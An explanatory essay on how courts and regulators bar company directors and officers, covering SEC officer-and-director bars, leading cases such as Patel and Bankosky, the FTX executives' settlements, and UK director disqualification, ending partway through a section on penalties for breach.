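# Barring directors and officers from office, and whether AI systems can be barred

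## What does it mean to bar someone from running a company?

A bar is an order, or a binding promise, that keeps a named person out of a type of position. Courts and regulators use bars against company directors and executives whose past conduct suggests they will do harm if they stay in charge of a business. The person keeps their liberty and may earn a living in other ways, but may not hold the kind of post in which they did the damage, either for a term of years or for life. Several decades of experience with bars are now relevant to whether authorities could keep an AI system out of a role in a similar way, and whether doing so would make anyone safer.

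### Directors and officers

A company can own property, borrow money and sue in its own name, but people have to make its decisions. The law gives that job to a board of directors. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many of the largest American companies, a corporation's business "shall be managed by or under the direction of" its board. According to a textbook on Open Casebook, every American state has an equivalent rule. In Delaware, a board may have just one member, every director must be a human being, and a majority vote at a meeting with a quorum counts as the board's act. Shareholders elect the directors but do not run the business.

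Officers are the senior executives, such as the chief executive and the head of finance. Delaware law leaves their titles and duties to each company's bylaws or board. *Functions And Powers Of Directors* describes officers as carrying out policies that the board has "supposedly" fixed. The hedge is fair, because directors of a large company see much of the business through reports that the officers prepare. Delaware law protects a director who relies on such reports in good faith. A finance chief who falsifies the figures can therefore lead an honest board into publishing false accounts. This is one good reason to bar officers as well as directors.

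A company's conduct depends on who its directors and officers are because outsiders check so little of what they decide. Directors owe the company and its shareholders duties of loyalty and care, but the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes a legal tradition of deferring to the business judgment of directors who respect those duties. Shareholders must consent to some major transactions, but not to most decisions. British directors have similar freedom, but they must keep records, prepare and file accounts, pay the company's tax, and tell the other shareholders if they stand to gain personally from a deal. According to the UK government's guidance *Running a limited company*, a director may hire an accountant to do some of this work but stays legally responsible for it.

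In the smallest companies, one person may be the only director and own all the shares, so nobody inside the company can overrule them. Suppliers, customers and the tax authority all depend on that person's honesty. Because liability is limited, creditors usually cannot collect the company's unpaid debts from the director.

### Three kinds of bar

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices the securities markets, can ask a court for an officer-and-director bar. Under one provision, published on GovInfo, the court may bar someone who broke a particular anti-fraud rule from serving as an officer or director of any company that reports to the SEC if their conduct shows "unfitness" for the post. The bar can be permanent or last for a set period.

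The United Kingdom's Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986 also applies to small private companies. For up to 15 years, a disqualified person may not be a director or take part, directly or indirectly, in promoting, forming or managing a company. A court can order disqualification. The director can instead give an undertaking, a binding promise with the same effect as an order, as the Insolvency Service's *Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986 and failed companies* (2025) explains.

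Finance has its own system under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, which lets the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, make a prohibition order against an individual who does not appear to be "a fit and proper person" to work in regulated finance. The original text of the Act allowed the regulator to forbid one function, a class of functions or all of them. At its broadest, a prohibition order amounts to an industry bar, which is a ban on working in a whole industry. Other regulated industries have bars of the same kind.

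### Dismissal, fines and prison

A bar is imposed from outside the company and still applies when the person moves to another one. Shareholders can dismiss a director themselves. The *Companies Act 2006* lets those of a British company do so by ordinary resolution, a simple majority vote, whatever the director's contract says, and Delaware shareholders can usually do the same without giving a reason. But dismissal ends only one post, and the director can join another board or set up a new business the next day. It also depends on shareholders wanting it, so it doesn't help creditors when the director owns the shares or when the shareholders profited from the misconduct.

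A fine leaves the person in post. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham observed in *The Rationale of Punishment* that when the penalty is a fixed sum and the profits of the offence vary, the penalty will often work as a "taxed licence", meaning that the offender pays and carries on. Fines are still the milder measure, and the FCA does not impose prohibition orders automatically. When the regulator has doubts about someone it has approved, the FCA Handbook (2025) commits it to considering whether a public censure or a financial penalty would be enough.

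Prison restricts a person far more than a bar does, and it requires a criminal conviction. Disqualification in the UK is a civil process, and the conduct behind it need not be a crime. Failing to keep proper accounting records, for example, can be enough. But a person who breaks a disqualification commits an offence that carries up to two years' imprisonment, and may become personally liable for debts the company incurs during that time. Bentham explained why a bar needs a separate penalty to enforce it. A law that only threatened to prevent a man from stealing, he wrote, would do little to stop him, so the legislator has to threaten a different kind of restraint.

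### Approval beforehand or exclusion afterwards

Anyone may become a director of an ordinary company unless a rule excludes them. Delaware law requires only that a director be a human being, although a company may add its own requirements. In Britain, Companies House, the official registry of companies, keeps a public register of disqualified directors, and people who are not on it do not need a regulator to certify their good character.

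Prior approval reverses the default, so nobody may take the role until a regulator or an employer has found them suitable. Britain applies this rule to the most senior managers in finance. The government introduced the current regime in 2016, when confidence in financial regulation was low after the financial crisis, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026).

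A list of barred people includes only those the authorities have already caught, so it does not stop a first offender or an old offender using a new name. Under prior approval, doubt about a candidate is enough to keep them out, and an unknown candidate has to supply evidence, but every honest applicant faces delay and paperwork. Approval is not much better than a list at spotting someone who has never done wrong but is about to, since past conduct is most of the evidence an examiner has.

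British regulators have moved some way back towards the list. In April 2026, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, gave firms up to 12 weeks to submit an application for a senior manager (FCA, 2026). The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026) adds that the candidate can act in the role until the regulator decides. The extra time is only for unexpected or temporary changes, according to *FCA and PRA streamline and simplify senior managers regime* (Brusnahan, 2026), but while it lasts, a person the regulator has not examined is doing the job. The Treasury also plans legislation that would allow a large cut in the number of roles needing advance approval.

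### What a sanction can do

Bentham thought punishment exists to control action. In chapter 13 of his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, he wrote that it can do this by working on the offender's will, on the offender's physical power, or on the will of other people who see what happened. He called the second of these incapacitation in an 1802 letter to the Home Secretary, now in *Panopticon versus New South Wales and other writings on Australia* (2022). It prevents further offences by the same individual "by depriving him of the power to do the like".

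In *Corporate Incapacitation*, the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis (2019) uses a test he takes from Bentham, under which a sanction incapacitates an offender if he could not commit the offence even if he chose to. If a court bars a company from the line of business in which it cheated its customers, the company loses the opportunity to repeat the offence, even if its managers are as dishonest as before. Diamantis was replying to Thomas (2019), who had argued in *Incapacitating Criminal Corporations* that the law can incapacitate a company even though nobody can lock one up. They disagree about whether incapacitation should be a goal in its own right, but both accept that some sanctions incapacitate companies.

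Deterrence leaves people able to offend but gives them a reason not to. GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* lists the need to deter "such person and other persons" among the factors the SEC may consider when deciding on a money penalty against an executive. Rehabilitation aims for a lasting change in what the offender wants or habitually does. For example, a company that settles with prosecutors may have to build internal reporting channels and train its staff, in the hope that its people will stop choosing to break the law.

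Retribution means punishing offenders because they deserve to suffer for the wrong, whether or not the suffering does any good. *10B–5 and the “Unfitness” Question* (Barnard, 2005) interprets the forfeitures and heavier criminal penalties in the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 as an effort to punish executives who violate the law. Bentham would not have accepted retribution as a sufficient reason to punish. He allowed that punishment gives victims some satisfaction, but thought this could not justify a penalty on its own because it never equals the pain the penalty causes.

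One sanction can do several of these things at once, so its effects alone do not show its purpose. To tell the purposes apart, Diamantis proposes asking whether the authorities would still impose the sanction if they could reach their other goals without it. Lawyers dispute which purpose bars on directors serve.

In practice, a bar on a person passes Bentham's test only in part. A disqualified director can still walk into an office and give orders. The bar removes the open and lawful exercise of the role, and how much that matters depends on other people. A bank or a business partner can look the name up on the register. American public companies have to publish the name, age and position of their executive officers, as Cooley's *Officer Definitions* (2025) sets out, so a barred person could hardly serve as one unnoticed. A barred person could more easily run a family firm that lists a cousin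 as its director. Where nobody checks, it is mainly fear of prosecution that keeps the barred person out, so the order works as a deterrent even though it looks like incapacitation.

### How much harm a bar prevents

A simple formula separates the quantities that decide how much harm a bar prevents by incapacitation:

H = r × h × T × (1 − e) × (1 − s)

- H is the harm prevented.
- r is the number of harmful acts a year that the person would commit without the bar.
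- h is the average loss from each act.
- T is the length of the bar in years.
- e is the share of the harm that happens anyway, because the person acts in the role despite the bar (evasion) or does similar harm in a role that the bar does not cover (displacement).
- s is the share of the remaining harm that whoever takes over the role commits instead (replacement).

In an invented example, a director would commit one harmful act every five years (r = 0.2), and each act would cost its victims £100,000. A court bars the director for eight years, so the harm at stake is 0.2 × £100,000 × 8 = £160,000. If a quarter of that harm happens despite the bar (e = 0.25), the bar stops the director from causing the other £120,000. If a replacement then causes a fifth of that amount (s = 0.2), or £24,000, the bar prevents £96,000 overall, which is 60% of the harm at stake.

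Because the terms multiply, a bar that looks severe can prevent little harm if either e or s is high. If s rises to 0.8 in the same example, the bar prevents only £24,000, or 15%. A high s is plausible where the harm comes more from the job than from the person. For instance, if a sales target can hardly be met honestly, the manager who fills the vacancy will face the same target. The court controls T directly but has much less control over the other terms. r describes what the person would have done without the bar, so nobody can observe it once the bar is in place.

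Bentham objected to transportation, the practice of shipping convicts to Australia, largely because of the crimes they could commit there. A thief in New South Wales could not pick a pocket in London, but he could still steal in the colony, and Bentham accused ministers of treating those thefts as if they had never happened. He also thought transportation would get steadily worse at keeping convicts from returning. Anyone who judges a bar only by what happens in the posts it covers would be making the same mistake, because a barred person can still do harm elsewhere.

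The formula leaves out two large items, the first of which is deterrence of others. A bar on one director may frighten many others into keeping proper books, but H does not include this effect. Bentham thought it was the most important effect of punishment, because the people tempted to offend greatly outnumber the person punished.

The second is the loss of good work. Most people who run companies badly also do something useful there, such as employing staff or filling orders. In the invented case, the bar prevents £12,000 of harm a year. If the director's honest work was worth over £12,000 a year more than a substitute's, the bar costs more than it saves unless it also deters other people. British law makes some allowance for this by letting a disqualified person ask the court for permission to help run a named company. The person will usually have to show a reasonable need for it and satisfy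 the court that the public will be adequately protected. The court can attach conditions. Permission saves some of the useful work, but it also restores some of the opportunity for harm that the bar removed.

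## When can the SEC bar someone from public companies?

Many defendants facing an officer-and-director bar concede that they broke the anti-fraud rules, or settle without contesting it, so the argument is usually about whether they are unfit to serve. Congress has never defined unfitness, so judges have had to decide what makes a person unfit to run a public company and whether that person will still be unfit many years later.

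### How the SEC got the power

Before 1990, the SEC had no statute to rely on when it asked for these bars. It used the general equitable powers of the federal courts, which allow a judge who orders someone not to break the law again to add further orders that make a repeat less likely. Most people who were barred agreed to it in a settlement, so courts rarely had to say whether the power existed. Barnard, in *Rule 10b-5 and the "Unfitness" Question*, found just one published opinion from those years that included a lifetime bar. Stephen Cutler, the SEC's enforcement director in 2002, put the total at about 100 people, as Jones notes in *Unfit for Duty* (2014). The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, confirmed the power in *SEC v. Posner* in 1994, when Congress had already written it into law.

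The Remedies Act of 1990 let a court bar a violator whose conduct showed "substantial unfitness" to serve as an officer or director. The court could attach conditions to the bar. The SEC had wanted the power to impose bars without going to court, but Congress refused until it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Act also lowered the standard to "unfitness". The senators who reported on the bill thought the old standard was "inordinately high" and was leading courts to refuse bars even for egregious misconduct, as quoted by the Second Circuit in *SEC v. Bankosky* (2013).

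### Which companies and jobs a bar covers

A bar applies to any company that has registered a class of securities under section 12 of the Securities Exchange Act, or that must file reports under section 15(d). Section 12 covers companies listed on an American stock exchange and unlisted companies with many shareholders, while section 15(d) covers companies that have sold shares or bonds to the public in a registered offering.

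A barred person can still found, own and run a private company of any size, and can work for a public company below the rank of officer. Preventing them from working as a broker or investment adviser requires a separate industry bar.

These limits can leave a large gap. Brent Bankosky worked on licensing deals at the drug company Takeda, where his title was "senior director" although he was neither a director in the legal sense nor an officer. Between 2008 and 2011 he bought options in four companies that were negotiating with Takeda, and he made $63,000 on two of them. A court barred him from serving as an officer or director of a public company for ten years. The bar kept him from more senior posts with greater access to inside information, but he could still take another job like the one he had abused.

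Some bars apply to people who seem unlikely to want the posts they are barred from. Barnard describes lifetime bars against the promoter of an ostrich-breeding scheme and the organisers of high-pressure telephone sales operations, none of whom had apparently ever been an officer or director of a public company. She thought these bars made little sense because nobody would offer such people a board seat. But a promoter who registers his own company's shares doesn't need anyone to offer him one, so the bars may have been somewhat more useful than she suggests.

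### The six factors

Jayne Barnard proposed a set of factors for judging unfitness in a 1992 law review article. Judge Robert Patterson, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, adopted six of them the following year in *SEC v. Shah*, and the Second Circuit endorsed them in 1995 in *SEC v. Patel*. They are:

1. how egregious the violation was
2. whether the defendant is a repeat offender
3. the defendant's role or position at the time of the fraud
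4. the defendant's degree of scienter, the legal term for a guilty state of mind, such as an intention to deceive
5. the defendant's financial stake in the violation
6. how likely the misconduct is to recur

A judge may leave some of these out and add others. The appeals court will overturn the decision only if it is firmly convinced that the trial judge made a clear error of judgment.

### Patel, Shah and Farrell

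Ratilal Patel was a founder, director and senior vice president of Par Pharmaceutical, which made generic drugs. In November 1987, Par asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve its version of a blood-pressure drug. A backdated certificate in the application hid that Par had run the required tests on a different formulation. Patel knew this, and early in 1988 he sold 75,000 Par shares for about $1.58 million. When Par announced a recall in July 1989, the share price fell 28.75% in two trading days. The trial court applied that percentage to his proceeds and ordered him to give up $453,203, the loss he had avoided by selling early.

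Patterson then went through the six factors. He did not think the violation egregious compared with other people's, and it was Patel's first. Patel had shown "some scienter" but had not traded in secret. But Patel had misused his position, even handing an FDA inspector a switched sample, and he alone had profited from the share sales. The judge reasoned that future misconduct was likely enough to justify a lifetime bar because Patel had founded the company and abused his post there.

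The appeals court disagreed. Judge Miner (1995), in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Patel*, wrote that these facts only described what had happened and could not support a prediction of future misconduct. A lifetime bar deprives people of their livelihood and stigmatizes them publicly, so a judge must identify facts that make a repeat likely before imposing one on a first offender. Miner also noted that the statute allows conditional and temporary bars. A court should therefore consider whether a bar from a single industry, or one of perhaps five years, would be enough, and should give reasons if it decides on a lifetime bar instead. It may also consider any criminal punishment, which in Patel's case was 27 months in prison.

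The court sent the case back for another decision, but according to Barnard, Patel settled first, accepting a lifetime bar in exchange for a lower fine.

In *Shah*, Patterson had used the same factors and refused to impose any bar. Shah was an executive at a Par subsidiary who had bribed FDA examiners and traded in Par's shares while the bribes were still secret. He already faced a $125,000 fine, a lifetime ban on working for drug companies and a three-year ban on working for government contractors. Patterson noted that Shah had avoided only small losses and had not hidden his trades, and he considered the risk of future misconduct "relatively slight".

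Both men were first offenders who traded openly on secrets they had helped to create, and both had pleaded guilty to crimes. Patel held the more senior post and avoided a bigger loss. Shah's existing ban from the drug industry may partly explain why they were treated differently, since it had already removed his most obvious opportunity to reoffend. Even so, these differences don't seem enough to turn a slight risk of reoffending into one that justifies a lifetime bar.

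In *SEC v. Farrell* (1996), another judge chose a limited bar of the kind Miner had recommended. Farrell was an outside director of a community bank, meaning a board member with no executive job there. He traded on news of a coming takeover of the bank, tipped off other people, and went to prison. The judge called him "a talented executive" who should be able to rebuild his life, and barred him permanently from the boards and senior posts of financial institutions but not from those of other companies. This limit does not fit the offence very well, because directors in every industry hear about takeovers before the public does. Farrell could have faced the same temptation on the board of a company outside finance. The judge seems to have been thinking more about how a wider bar would harm Farrell than about where he might offend again. Cutler was thinking of cases like this when he said in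 2002 that the courts had "simply lost their way" on bars.

### Do the factors help judges decide?

Jones argues that the six factors give judges little practical guidance. Nobody has said which of them matter most, how many must count against the defendant, what makes a fraud egregious, or when a temporary bar is better than a permanent one. She adds that many courts treat a clean record as proof that the person will not reoffend, so the sixth factor repeats the second. In her view, most judges go through the list and then do whatever they think appropriate. Patterson's two decisions support her, since he reached opposite results on similar facts without departing from the list.

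Her other complaint is that courts kept using the factors after Congress lowered the standard, which left the SEC no better off than before. The SEC argued in *Bankosky* that the factors no longer applied. The judges replied that anyone who is substantially unfit must also be unfit, so the factors were still relevant. This is true, but it only helps the SEC against people it could have barred under the old law. It doesn't help against people who are unfit but not substantially unfit, whom Congress wanted to reach.

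The outcome of *Bankosky* is harder to reconcile with her claim that nothing changed. The trial judge accepted that Bankosky was a first offender and that his conduct was not of the kind courts usually consider egregious. He had made only $63,000 and had never been an officer. He still received a ten-year bar, whereas Shah, who had bribed officials, received none. Two cases cannot establish a trend, but they suggest that judges can apply the old factors but require less to satisfy each one. The SEC also had little room to improve its record. By Barnard's count, which Jones cites, courts had refused a bar outright in only two reported cases before 2002, although in several others they gave the SEC less than it wanted.

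A different list would probably not help much. The SEC told the court that it preferred a set of factors from an older case about injunctions, but the judges found them very similar to the existing six. Barnard herself proposed nine new factors in 2005, including the losses to investors, the use of concealment and the credibility of the defendant's remorse. These are an improvement because a court can find them out, and they do not directly include how likely the misconduct is to recur. But the judge must still decide how much each factor should count.

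The deeper difficulty is that *Patel* requires judges to predict future misconduct. They need evidence about r in the earlier formula for the harm a bar prevents. This is the number of harmful acts a year that the person would commit if left in office. The best evidence is usually a record of earlier offences. A first offender has none, so the double counting that Jones complains about is hard to avoid. Judges may look at remorse instead, but then a defendant who argues his case too hard may lengthen his own bar. Bankosky's judge found no assurance against future misconduct because Bankosky kept disputing that he had done wrong.

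### Settlements, length and release

Most defendants settle before arguing about the factors, usually through a consent judgment. The defendant accepts the bar without admitting the SEC's allegations, and a judge approves the terms. Some settle only in part. Bankosky, for example, agreed to repay his profits and pay an equal penalty, but left the judge to decide whether to bar him. Both sides treated the SEC's allegations as true for that decision only.

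In a settlement, the SEC doesn't have to prove that the defendant is unfit, and the defendant avoids a public finding of unfitness. The two sides can also bargain over the bar. Patel's exchange of a lifetime bar for a smaller fine may have suited both sides, but the risk he posed to investors had not changed.

The statute sets no minimum or maximum length for a bar. Courts have imposed bars of six years, ten years and life. A temporary bar ends when its term expires. Someone under a permanent bar can ask the court to lift it under Rule 60(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which allows a judge to relieve a person of a judgment that is no longer fair to keep applying. The person generally has to show that circumstances have changed significantly, and someone who agreed to the bar has little ground to object that it is permanent. Barnard argued that courts should be willing to reconsider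 whether a person is unfit.

If the SEC imposed the bar itself, the request goes to the SEC, and a refusal may be hard to overturn. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, recently upheld the SEC's refusal to modify an earlier settlement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for August 2026* (2026).

### Bars without a jury

In the SEC's own proceedings, an administrative law judge or the commissioners decide the case without a jury. *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) put this arrangement in doubt. The SEC had found in-house that George Jarkesy, who managed investment funds, had committed fraud. According to Skadden's *Supreme Court Holding That SEC Actions Seeking Civil Penalties* (2024), the agency imposed a $300,000 penalty, ordered his firm to give up about $685,000, and barred him from the securities industry. The Supreme Court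 held that the Seventh Amendment, which protects the right to a jury in common-law cases, prevents the SEC from imposing civil penalties for securities fraud in its own proceedings.

The justices gave most weight to the remedy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026). A civil penalty punishes, and in English and early American practice, punishment was a matter for courts of law, which used juries. Courts of equity, which did not use juries, issued orders forbidding someone to do something. A bar looks more like one of these orders. Even in federal court, a jury decides only whether the defendant committed the fraud, and the judge then decides whether to impose a bar.

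The SEC has kept imposing industry bars in-house. Bloomberg Tax's *SEC Prevails Over Advisers' Challenge to In-House Proceedings* (2026) reports that Judge Christopher Cooper dismissed a challenge to this practice by two former investment advisers, Michael and David Sztrom, in January 2026. Cooper read *Jarkesy* as a ruling about civil penalties and followed an older appeals decision approving in-house bars, according to DLA Piper's *SEC industry bars post-Jarkesy* (2026). The Sztroms have filed a notice of appeal. In September 2026, the SEC barred the fund manager Louis Navellier from the industry in the same kind of proceeding, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC gives Navellier's firm 60 days to wind down, bars founder* (2026).

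These cases leave the question open for officer-and-director bars. The Sztroms had settled a fraud case in federal court, and Navellier had lost one, before the SEC began to consider a bar. The 2002 Act allows the SEC to impose an officer-and-director bar without an earlier court case, so the SEC itself would decide whether the fraud took place, which is much closer to what it did to Jarkesy.

Some appeals judges would probably object to the SEC imposing bars in-house. In March 2026, the Fifth Circuit threw out a Federal Trade Commission order that restricted how the software company Intuit could advertise. The order involved no money, but the judges held that a claim so similar to traditional fraud had to go to a court whatever the remedy. The same reasoning would threaten an in-house bar based on fraud. The Congressional Research Service describes two appeals decisions that let regulators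 penalise bank officers and directors in-house, but those judges relied on the long history of government control over banks, and ordinary public companies have no such history.

Another appeals court avoided the question in March 2026. In *Smith v. SEC*, Judge Readler (2026) left in place an industry bar on a brokerage owner who had not raised his jury argument before the SEC. But Readler wrote that the man "may well have been entitled to a jury trial", as Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) reported. The case also involved a $130,000 restitution order, so it is unclear whether his remark would apply to a bar alone.

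*Jarkesy* probably has little practical effect on officer-and-director bars. Defendants who settle give up a trial anyway. In a contested fraud case, the SEC usually wants a penalty too, which it must now seek in court, and it can ask for the bar there. Commentators disagree about how much the SEC used its in-house power before *Jarkesy*. Barnard wrote in 2005 that the SEC preferred it, while Jones, who had nine more years of practice to go on, wrote in 2014 that the SEC had rarely used it.

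### The FTX executives' bars

On 19 December 2025, the SEC filed settlements with three former colleagues of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Caroline Ellison accepted a ten-year officer-and-director bar, and Gary Wang and Nishad Singh accepted eight-year bars, according to the SEC's *Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang, and Nishad Singh* (2025). All three also agreed to permanent orders against breaking the anti-fraud rules and to five-year injunctions against particular conduct. Judge P. Kevin Castel approved the settlements four days later, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX, Alameda Execs' SEC Officer-Director Bars Get Court Approval* (2025).

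No judge had to decide whether the three were unfit, but they did not deny the allegations, so the six factors can be applied to them. The fraud was far larger than Patel's. The SEC alleged that FTX raised more than $1.8 billion from investors by claiming to be a safe platform, while secretly giving Bankman-Fried's hedge fund, Alameda Research, almost unlimited credit funded with customers' money. Ellison was Alameda's chief executive. Wang was FTX's chief technology officer and owned part of Alameda. Singh, a co-lead engineer, had the least senior title.

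The allegations about their state of mind are also serious. Wang and Singh wrote the code that let customers' money flow to Alameda, and Ellison knew about the arrangement and used the money for trading. Wang and Singh had a personal stake because they received "loans" from the diverted funds. The SEC did not mention a loan to Ellison or an earlier violation by any of the three. The best evidence that they are unlikely to break the law again is that they all pleaded guilty to crimes and testified against Bankman-Fried.

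A judge could have justified a lifetime bar on these facts, at least for Ellison and Wang, but Ellison received the same ten years as Bankosky, whose insider trading had earned him $63,000. Cooperation and bargaining probably explain this, since the factors do not. The SEC still seeks longer bars when it starts a case. Morrison Foerster reported that in August 2026 the SEC sought permanent bars against two former executives of Tricolor, a car lender that had raised over $1.9 billion from investors, although one of the executives had already pleaded guilty.

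The length of the FTX bars may matter less than which companies they cover. FTX and Alameda were private companies that did not report to the SEC. If a court had imposed the same bars at the start of 2019, before the alleged fraud began, Ellison, Wang and Singh could still lawfully have taken the jobs in which they committed it.

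## How does the United Kingdom disqualify company directors?

A British disqualification would have kept the FTX executives out of private companies as well as public ones, because the *Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986* covers both. Under section 6, which the authorities use in most cases, the judge decides whether a director's past conduct makes them unfit to help manage a company. If it does, the judge must disqualify them for at least two years, even if a repeat seems unlikely. An American judge, by contrast, has to predict whether the defendant will do harm again, and can refuse to impose a bar.

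### From a failed company to a disqualification

A case usually starts when a company cannot pay its debts and someone else takes control of it. This may be an insolvency practitioner, who acts as liquidator or administrator, or it may be the official receiver, a public official who winds up companies on a court's order. Whoever takes control has three months to report on the conduct of everyone who was a director at the time or in the previous three years. The report goes to the Insolvency Service, the government agency that investigates directors on behalf of the Secretary of State for Business and Trade.

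According to the Insolvency Service's *Corporate Civil Enforcement Reforms Consultation* (2026), the share of company insolvencies with signs of misconduct by a director rose from 10% in 2019 to 17% in 2023. The agency cannot follow up every suspicion, so it picks the cases that matter most to the public. Its investigators can require anyone to supply information or records about a director's conduct, and they try to get the director's explanation early. A separate department then decides whether to seek a disqualification.

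If the agency decides to go ahead, it writes to the director with a summary of the allegations and the length of disqualification it wants. The director can fight the case in court or offer an undertaking. The agency often accepts a shorter period for an undertaking, and it does not normally claim its costs if the director gives one before court proceedings begin.

Most directors settle at this point. In 2024/25, undertakings given before proceedings made up 81% of all disqualifications. They took an average of 22 months after the insolvency, compared with 37 months for a court order. During that time, the director can keep running other companies.

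The public may not gain from accepting a shorter disqualification in return for an earlier start. The discount reduces T, the length of the bar in the earlier formula, whereas delay alone does not, because a disqualification that starts late also ends late. The earlier start is worth a discount if the director is most dangerous soon after the company fails. This is plausible, since some directors respond to insolvency by "phoenixing", or starting the same business again in a new company and leaving the debts behind.

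A director who refuses to settle gets a hearing. Both sides submit sworn written statements and can call witnesses, and the judge decides whether the director is unfit and how long any disqualification should last. The judge usually orders a director who loses to pay the government's costs. The agency thinks many directors probably give an undertaking because they fear these costs. It adds that directors of large companies worry less because they tend to have insurance. A director of a small company may therefore accept a disqualification that a richer one would have contested.

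### The main routes in the Act

Section 2 lets a court disqualify someone it convicts of an indictable offence, meaning one serious enough for the Crown Court, in connection with forming, managing or closing a company. The Sentencing Council's *Disqualification from being a company director* confirms that both magistrates' courts and the Crown Court have this power. Magistrates can disqualify someone for up to five years and the Crown Court for up to 15, but neither has to do so.

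Section 6 covers unfit conduct by directors of failed companies, and a judge who finds a director unfit under it must disqualify them. It originally applied only if the company had entered an insolvency process, so it did not cover directors whose companies were dissolved without one, even if debts were left unpaid. Parliament extended it to those directors in December 2021, and the change took full effect in February 2022, according to the notes to the *Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986*. Nobody takes control of a dissolved company, so nobody has to report on its directors, and the agency relies mainly on complaints from the public and its own intelligence.

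Section 8 lets the Secretary of State apply to the High Court when an investigation suggests that a director is unfit, even if the company is healthy and still trading. Until 2015, the evidence had to come from particular official inquiries into companies. It can now come from any source, so the Home Office can pass on a case about illegal workers, and the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), can pass on one about unpaid minimum wages. The judge in *Secretary of State for Trade & Industry v Amiss & Ors* noted that section 8 sets no minimum period of disqualification and no time limit for applying. Under section 6, the government must normally apply within three years of the insolvency or dissolution. The test of unfitness is the same under both sections.

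Other sections cover narrower problems, such as breaches of competition law and persistent failure to file company documents. Bankrupt people also may not run companies without a court's permission.

### Unfitness and the three brackets

Michael Cruddas, a chartered accountant, was a director of five companies that all became insolvent. By the directors' own figures, the companies owed creditors over £559,000 more than they could pay. He admitted in court that he was unfit, and the trial judge emphasised the duties to keep accounting records, file annual returns and prepare accounts. In the leading appeal judgment on the Act, *Re Sevenoaks Stationers (Retail) Ltd*, Dillon (1990) wrote that it would have been "perverse" to find him fit.

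In a later case published by the National Archives, the trial judge accepted that an ordinary commercial misjudgement does not make a director unfit. Without that limit, section 6 would force courts to disqualify people for taking risks that went wrong, even though limited liability exists partly to let people take such risks.

The Cruddas case was the first appeal against a disqualification order to reach the Court of Appeal, and no court had yet set guidelines on how long orders should last. In 1989, the High Court made 115 orders under section 6, only one of them for more than five years. County courts made 123, of which 18 were for more than five years. Dillon found the difference "somewhat disturbing", because the choice of court often depended on where a creditor had found it convenient to start the winding-up. He divided the range of possible lengths into three brackets, which courts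 have used since the judgment was reported in 1991.

| Bracket | Length | Dillon's description | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Over 10 years | Particularly serious cases, which may include directors disqualified once already | Covid loans for three companies with no sign of trading (13 years) |
| Middle | 6 to 10 years | Serious cases that do not merit the top bracket | Misconduct without dishonesty in the later National Archives case (7 years) |
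| Minimum | 2 to 5 years | Relatively not very serious | Careless failures to file accounts or keep adequate records |

The brackets mostly rank cases by seriousness without defining what makes a case serious. Jones found the same weakness in the American factors, but it does less harm in Britain. A British judge who is unsure about a case can set the ban a few years too long or too short, whereas Patterson's two decisions in New York were no bar and a bar for life.

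### Three companies and three Covid loans

The Insolvency Service's *Disqualification*, a set of notes for insolvency practitioners, gives the example of Mr A, the sole director of three companies. He had each company take out a £50,000 Bounce Back Loan, a government-backed loan meant to help businesses through the pandemic. None of the companies was eligible, because there was no evidence that any of them had ever traded. Mr A gave an undertaking not to act as a director for 13 years.

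Section 6 lets the authorities consider a director's conduct at several companies together, so they did not have to treat each loan as a separate £50,000 case. The 13-year ban is well into the top bracket. The agency does not mention any earlier disqualification, so the length probably reflects the seriousness of the conduct alone. Directors who give undertakings often receive shorter bans, so a court might have imposed one even closer to the 15-year maximum.

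A second example is harder to reconcile with the brackets. Mr B and Mr C were directors of a company that borrowed £50,000 after claiming a turnover of £200,000, when its true turnover was no more than £7,600. Mr B accepted 11 years. Mr C shared responsibility for that loan and obtained another £50,000 through his own company, which was entitled to £9,743 at most, but he accepted only ten years. He may have cooperated more, or the agency's summary may have omitted mitigating facts. No judge gives reasons for an undertaking, so outsiders can hardly check whether the agency treats similar directors alike. Dillon wanted consistency in court orders, which are now a minority of disqualifications.

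### What a disqualified person may not do

Disqualification stops a person from directing, forming or managing companies, and from acting as the receiver of a company's property or as an insolvency practitioner. The ban on directing applies whatever the person's job title, because the Act treats anyone who occupies the position of director as a director.

The restrictions also apply to limited liability partnerships, building societies and NHS foundation trusts, and to foreign companies that do business or hold assets in Great Britain. *Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986 and failed companies* explains that many other bodies, including charities, schools, police authorities and the legal profession, add their own restrictions. A disqualified person can still take a job that involves no management, or trade as an individual without limited liability.

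The Act also deals with front people, such as the cousin in the earlier example who lends his name to a family firm. The disqualified person commits a crime by managing the company through him. If the cousin helps to run the company and knowingly follows the disqualified person's instructions, he becomes personally responsible for the debts the company takes on during that time. Once he has done so, the law presumes that he remained willing to do it again unless he shows otherwise. A court can also disqualify a person whose instructions led another director to behave in an unfit way. These rules give the cousin a good reason to refuse only if he thinks somebody will find out.

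When a disqualified person asks a court for permission to help run a company, the Secretary of State must appear at the hearing and point out anything relevant. The public register shows any permission the court gives. No court can allow a disqualified person to act as an insolvency practitioner.

Directors sometimes plan to seek the court's permission to act when they settle. In May 2021, Judge Paul Matthews decided an application to be a director of two companies from a man who had given an undertaking for three and a half years only 20 days earlier. An undertaking usually takes effect 21 days after the agency accepts it, so he could get a decision before his disqualification was due to begin. For someone who obtains permission this quickly, disqualification limits which companies they may run, possibly with conditions, more than it removes them from business.

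### Breaking a disqualification, and paying for the damage

The Crown Court can imprison someone for up to two years for breaking a disqualification, and a magistrates' court can do so for up to six months. Either court can impose a fine as well as or instead of a prison sentence. The offender may also face a further disqualification.

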